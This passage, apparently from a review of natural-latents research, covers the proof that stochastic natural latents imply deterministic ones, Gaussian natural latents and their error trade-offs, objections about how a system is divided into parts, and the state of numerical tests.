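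They introduced deterministic latents in July 2024, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, and preferred them to stochastic latents because they give a cleaner guarantee of translation. In the post announcing the new version of their 2025 paper, they blamed the earlier version's use of stochastic latents for an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. But stochastic latents are more general. In April 2025 they offered $500, in *$500 Bounty Problem*, for a proof that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one also exists.

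After four months they closed the bounty with a proof of their own, in a post whose title states the claim, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found that it was wrong, because one step could increase the error without limit. They then tried to prove the claim, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reports their partial results and a computer search for counterexamples. With two binary variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. With three values per variable, the highest reliable ratio was about 1.79.

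Lorell proved the claim in August 2026. He had spent about a month getting AI models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result, published in *Redux*, is that for any two variables with finitely many values and any latent V, some deterministic latent Γ satisfies

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C × [I(X; Y | V) + I(V; X | Y) + I(V; Y | X)],

with C = 1,771. A reader who had written out the same claim in Lean before seeing the post confirmed that Lorell's work proves that version too. Others used AI models to reduce the constant to 698 and then to 96, and to prove a similar result for any number of parts. They also showed that C must be at least 1.948, so Harwood and Gillen's searches had missed the worst cases.

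The coin example shows how much smaller the constant in the theorem's bound needs to be. With the flips split into two halves, the bias has a total error of about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. A constant latent, which summarises nothing, has a total error of 3.4 bits. The theorem is only useful for stochastic latents with errors far below a tenth of a bit. Lorell wanted a smaller constant and a simpler proof, and he had not studied the existing proof closely enough to say why the problem was so hard.

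The theorem also has to add the errors together. One reader wanted a version in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one, but another posted a counterexample that Claude Opus 5 had found. In it, X is a fair bit and Y is an unreliable copy of X. A stochastic latent can reveal X some of the time and stay blank otherwise, which explains a little of the dependence between X and Y and adds little redundancy error. A deterministic latent that explains at least as much has the full redundancy error of copying a variable, which can be arbitrarily many times larger.

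### A return to Gaussian systems

Three connected posts from 2026 applied natural latents to the kind of system that Wentworth simulated in 2021. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* argues that theorems about abstraction in general are hard even to state, and that researchers should first work out the case in which every variable is normally distributed. In that case, the formulas reduce to correlations.

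*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, by the same author, connects the two conditions to information theory from the 1970s. In 1973 Gács and Körner measured how much information two people can compute from their separate observations while being certain that their answers match. In 1975 Wyner measured the least information a latent can carry about two variables if they are to be independent given that latent. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures agree, and they rarely do. Suppose Bob sees a copy of Alice's fair bit, except that one time in a hundred a fresh random bit replaces it. Their bits share 0.955 bits of information, but constants are the only things Alice and Bob can compute with certainty that their answers match. For two normal variables with any correlation below 1, no exact natural latent carries any information.

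The interesting question is therefore how small the errors can be. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* starts from an identity that holds for any distribution:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error, in the stochastic sense. It grows with any information in Λ beyond what the parts share, and with any shared information that Λ fails to explain. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the post combines this identity with a recent result by Sula and Gastpar to find the best possible trade-off. If a correlation of r remains between the parts once you know Λ, the mediation error is −½ log₂(1 − r²), and the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least

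½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

These are the values for several correlations, in bits:

| Correlation ρ | Information shared | Redundancy error if mediation is exact | Smallest error if both are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The error rises towards half a bit as the variables become more alike, and is zero only when they are identical. The author concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. This is true in the model, but the last row is more encouraging. Strongly correlated variables can share any amount of information, while the smallest equal error never exceeds 0.21 bits, so the sharing is poor only when the correlation is weak.

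At a correlation of 0.8, tolerating a mediation error of only 0.05 bits reduces the redundancy error from 0.42 bits to 0.26.

The introduction also previews a result for parts with many variables each. Canonical correlation analysis splits the relationship between two such parts into independent pairs, each with its own correlation. The best latent reduces every correlation above a chosen level to that level and leaves the others unchanged. With correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a level of 0.3, for instance, the latent contains two components and leaves 0.14 bits unexplained.

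This gives a principled way to count the dimensions of a summary. Wentworth's cut-off in 2021 depended on rounding error. With a waterline, the researcher chooses how many bits to leave unexplained, and that choice determines the number of components. Because correlations weaken with distance, a summary should lose its components one at a time as each falls below the waterline, instead of gradually becoming vaguer. Wentworth's old network would suit a test of this prediction, since it would need only a canonical correlation analysis at several distances, but the posts report no such test. Their author acknowledges that the real universe is not even approximately Gaussian.

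### How to divide a system into parts

Every result so far takes the parts as given, so Chan and colleagues' objection about the choice of variables applies to natural latents too.

In their example of the pair of particles, the centre of mass has a variance of 100 and the separation has a variance of 1. If the parts are the two positions, a good natural latent exists and locates the centre of mass to within about 0.5. The exact centre of mass would fail, like the exact count of heads, because it and one position determine the other position. If the parts are the centre of mass and the separation, they share no information, and the natural latent is a constant. So "where the pair is" counts as a concept under the definition in only one of the two descriptions. Someone who uses the other description still observes the centre of mass, so no information is missing. But the theorem cannot guarantee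 a translation between people who use different descriptions, because it assumes that they use the same parts.

A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* made Wentworth's earlier argument from locality and added that an agent's sensors are local too. The argument settles the two-particle case, since each position belongs to one place and the centre of mass belongs to neither. It helps less with a neural network's internal variables, which need not have a spatial layout.

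Wentworth and Lorell answer in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* that many ways of dividing a system into parts lead to nearly the same latent. One of their examples is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. When the alignment is strong, any two large, distant chunks of the grid share one thing, the direction in which most magnets point, so the choice of chunks hardly matters. Single neighbouring magnets would be a bad choice of parts because they influence each other directly. Similarly, one can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome, and each picks out much the same animals.

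That is a good answer to someone who moves the boundaries between chunks, but the objection is about mixing the chunks together. Moving a boundary cannot turn two positions into a centre of mass and a separation. A reader also objected to the dog example, arguing that people know to look at fur and genomes only because they already have the concept of a dog.

Freedom to choose the parts can also make the definition too permissive to distinguish real abstractions from arbitrary groupings. One reader imagined taking a doughnut from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same proportion of large doughnuts, but only two have the same proportion of chocolate ones. Another reader suggested splitting each doughnut into its size and its flavour, so that size could have a natural latent across all three boxes. The same reader then noticed that some split of this kind would probably work for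 almost any collection, including car tyres, trees and philosophy papers.

### Numerical tests since 2023

Numerical work resumed after 2023, mostly on small systems with known answers. The test on 24 normal variables, the searches by Harwood and Gillen, and the Gaussian posts all checked theorems and conjectures about natural latents. In the Gaussian posts, a random search found no latent with an error below the predicted minimum. These results support the mathematics, but they don't test whether the physical world has small natural latents or whether learners find them.

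The attempts on realistic systems went worse. The unsuccessful image editor was meant to work by changing natural latents inside an image generator. Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks of 2024 on fluid mechanics. They hoped natural latents would let a simulator find its own summary statistics at each scale, which human experts now have to do. The project had produced nothing notable by the end of the year, and by then they had started another project with an image generator. A year later, Wentworth described natural latents as the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and said his main focus had moved to finding the next one.

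Progress has been slow partly because a learner has to store many overlapping concepts at once. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, another researcher's explanation of Wentworth and Lorell's work, gives the example of a ball, which flies as a unit when thrown. Many other objects do the same, so it is unclear whether a mind should store that fact under "ball" or somewhere more general. Nobody knows how far the environment determines the answer, and the post says that this greatly complicates experiments on latents.

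The published work also proposes easier tests but reports no results from them. Wentworth and Lorell suggested searching ordinary datasets for sets of three variables in which any two are independent given the third, a sign of a stochastic natural latent. The Gaussian posts suggested checking whether the representations in neural networks lose their components one at a time.
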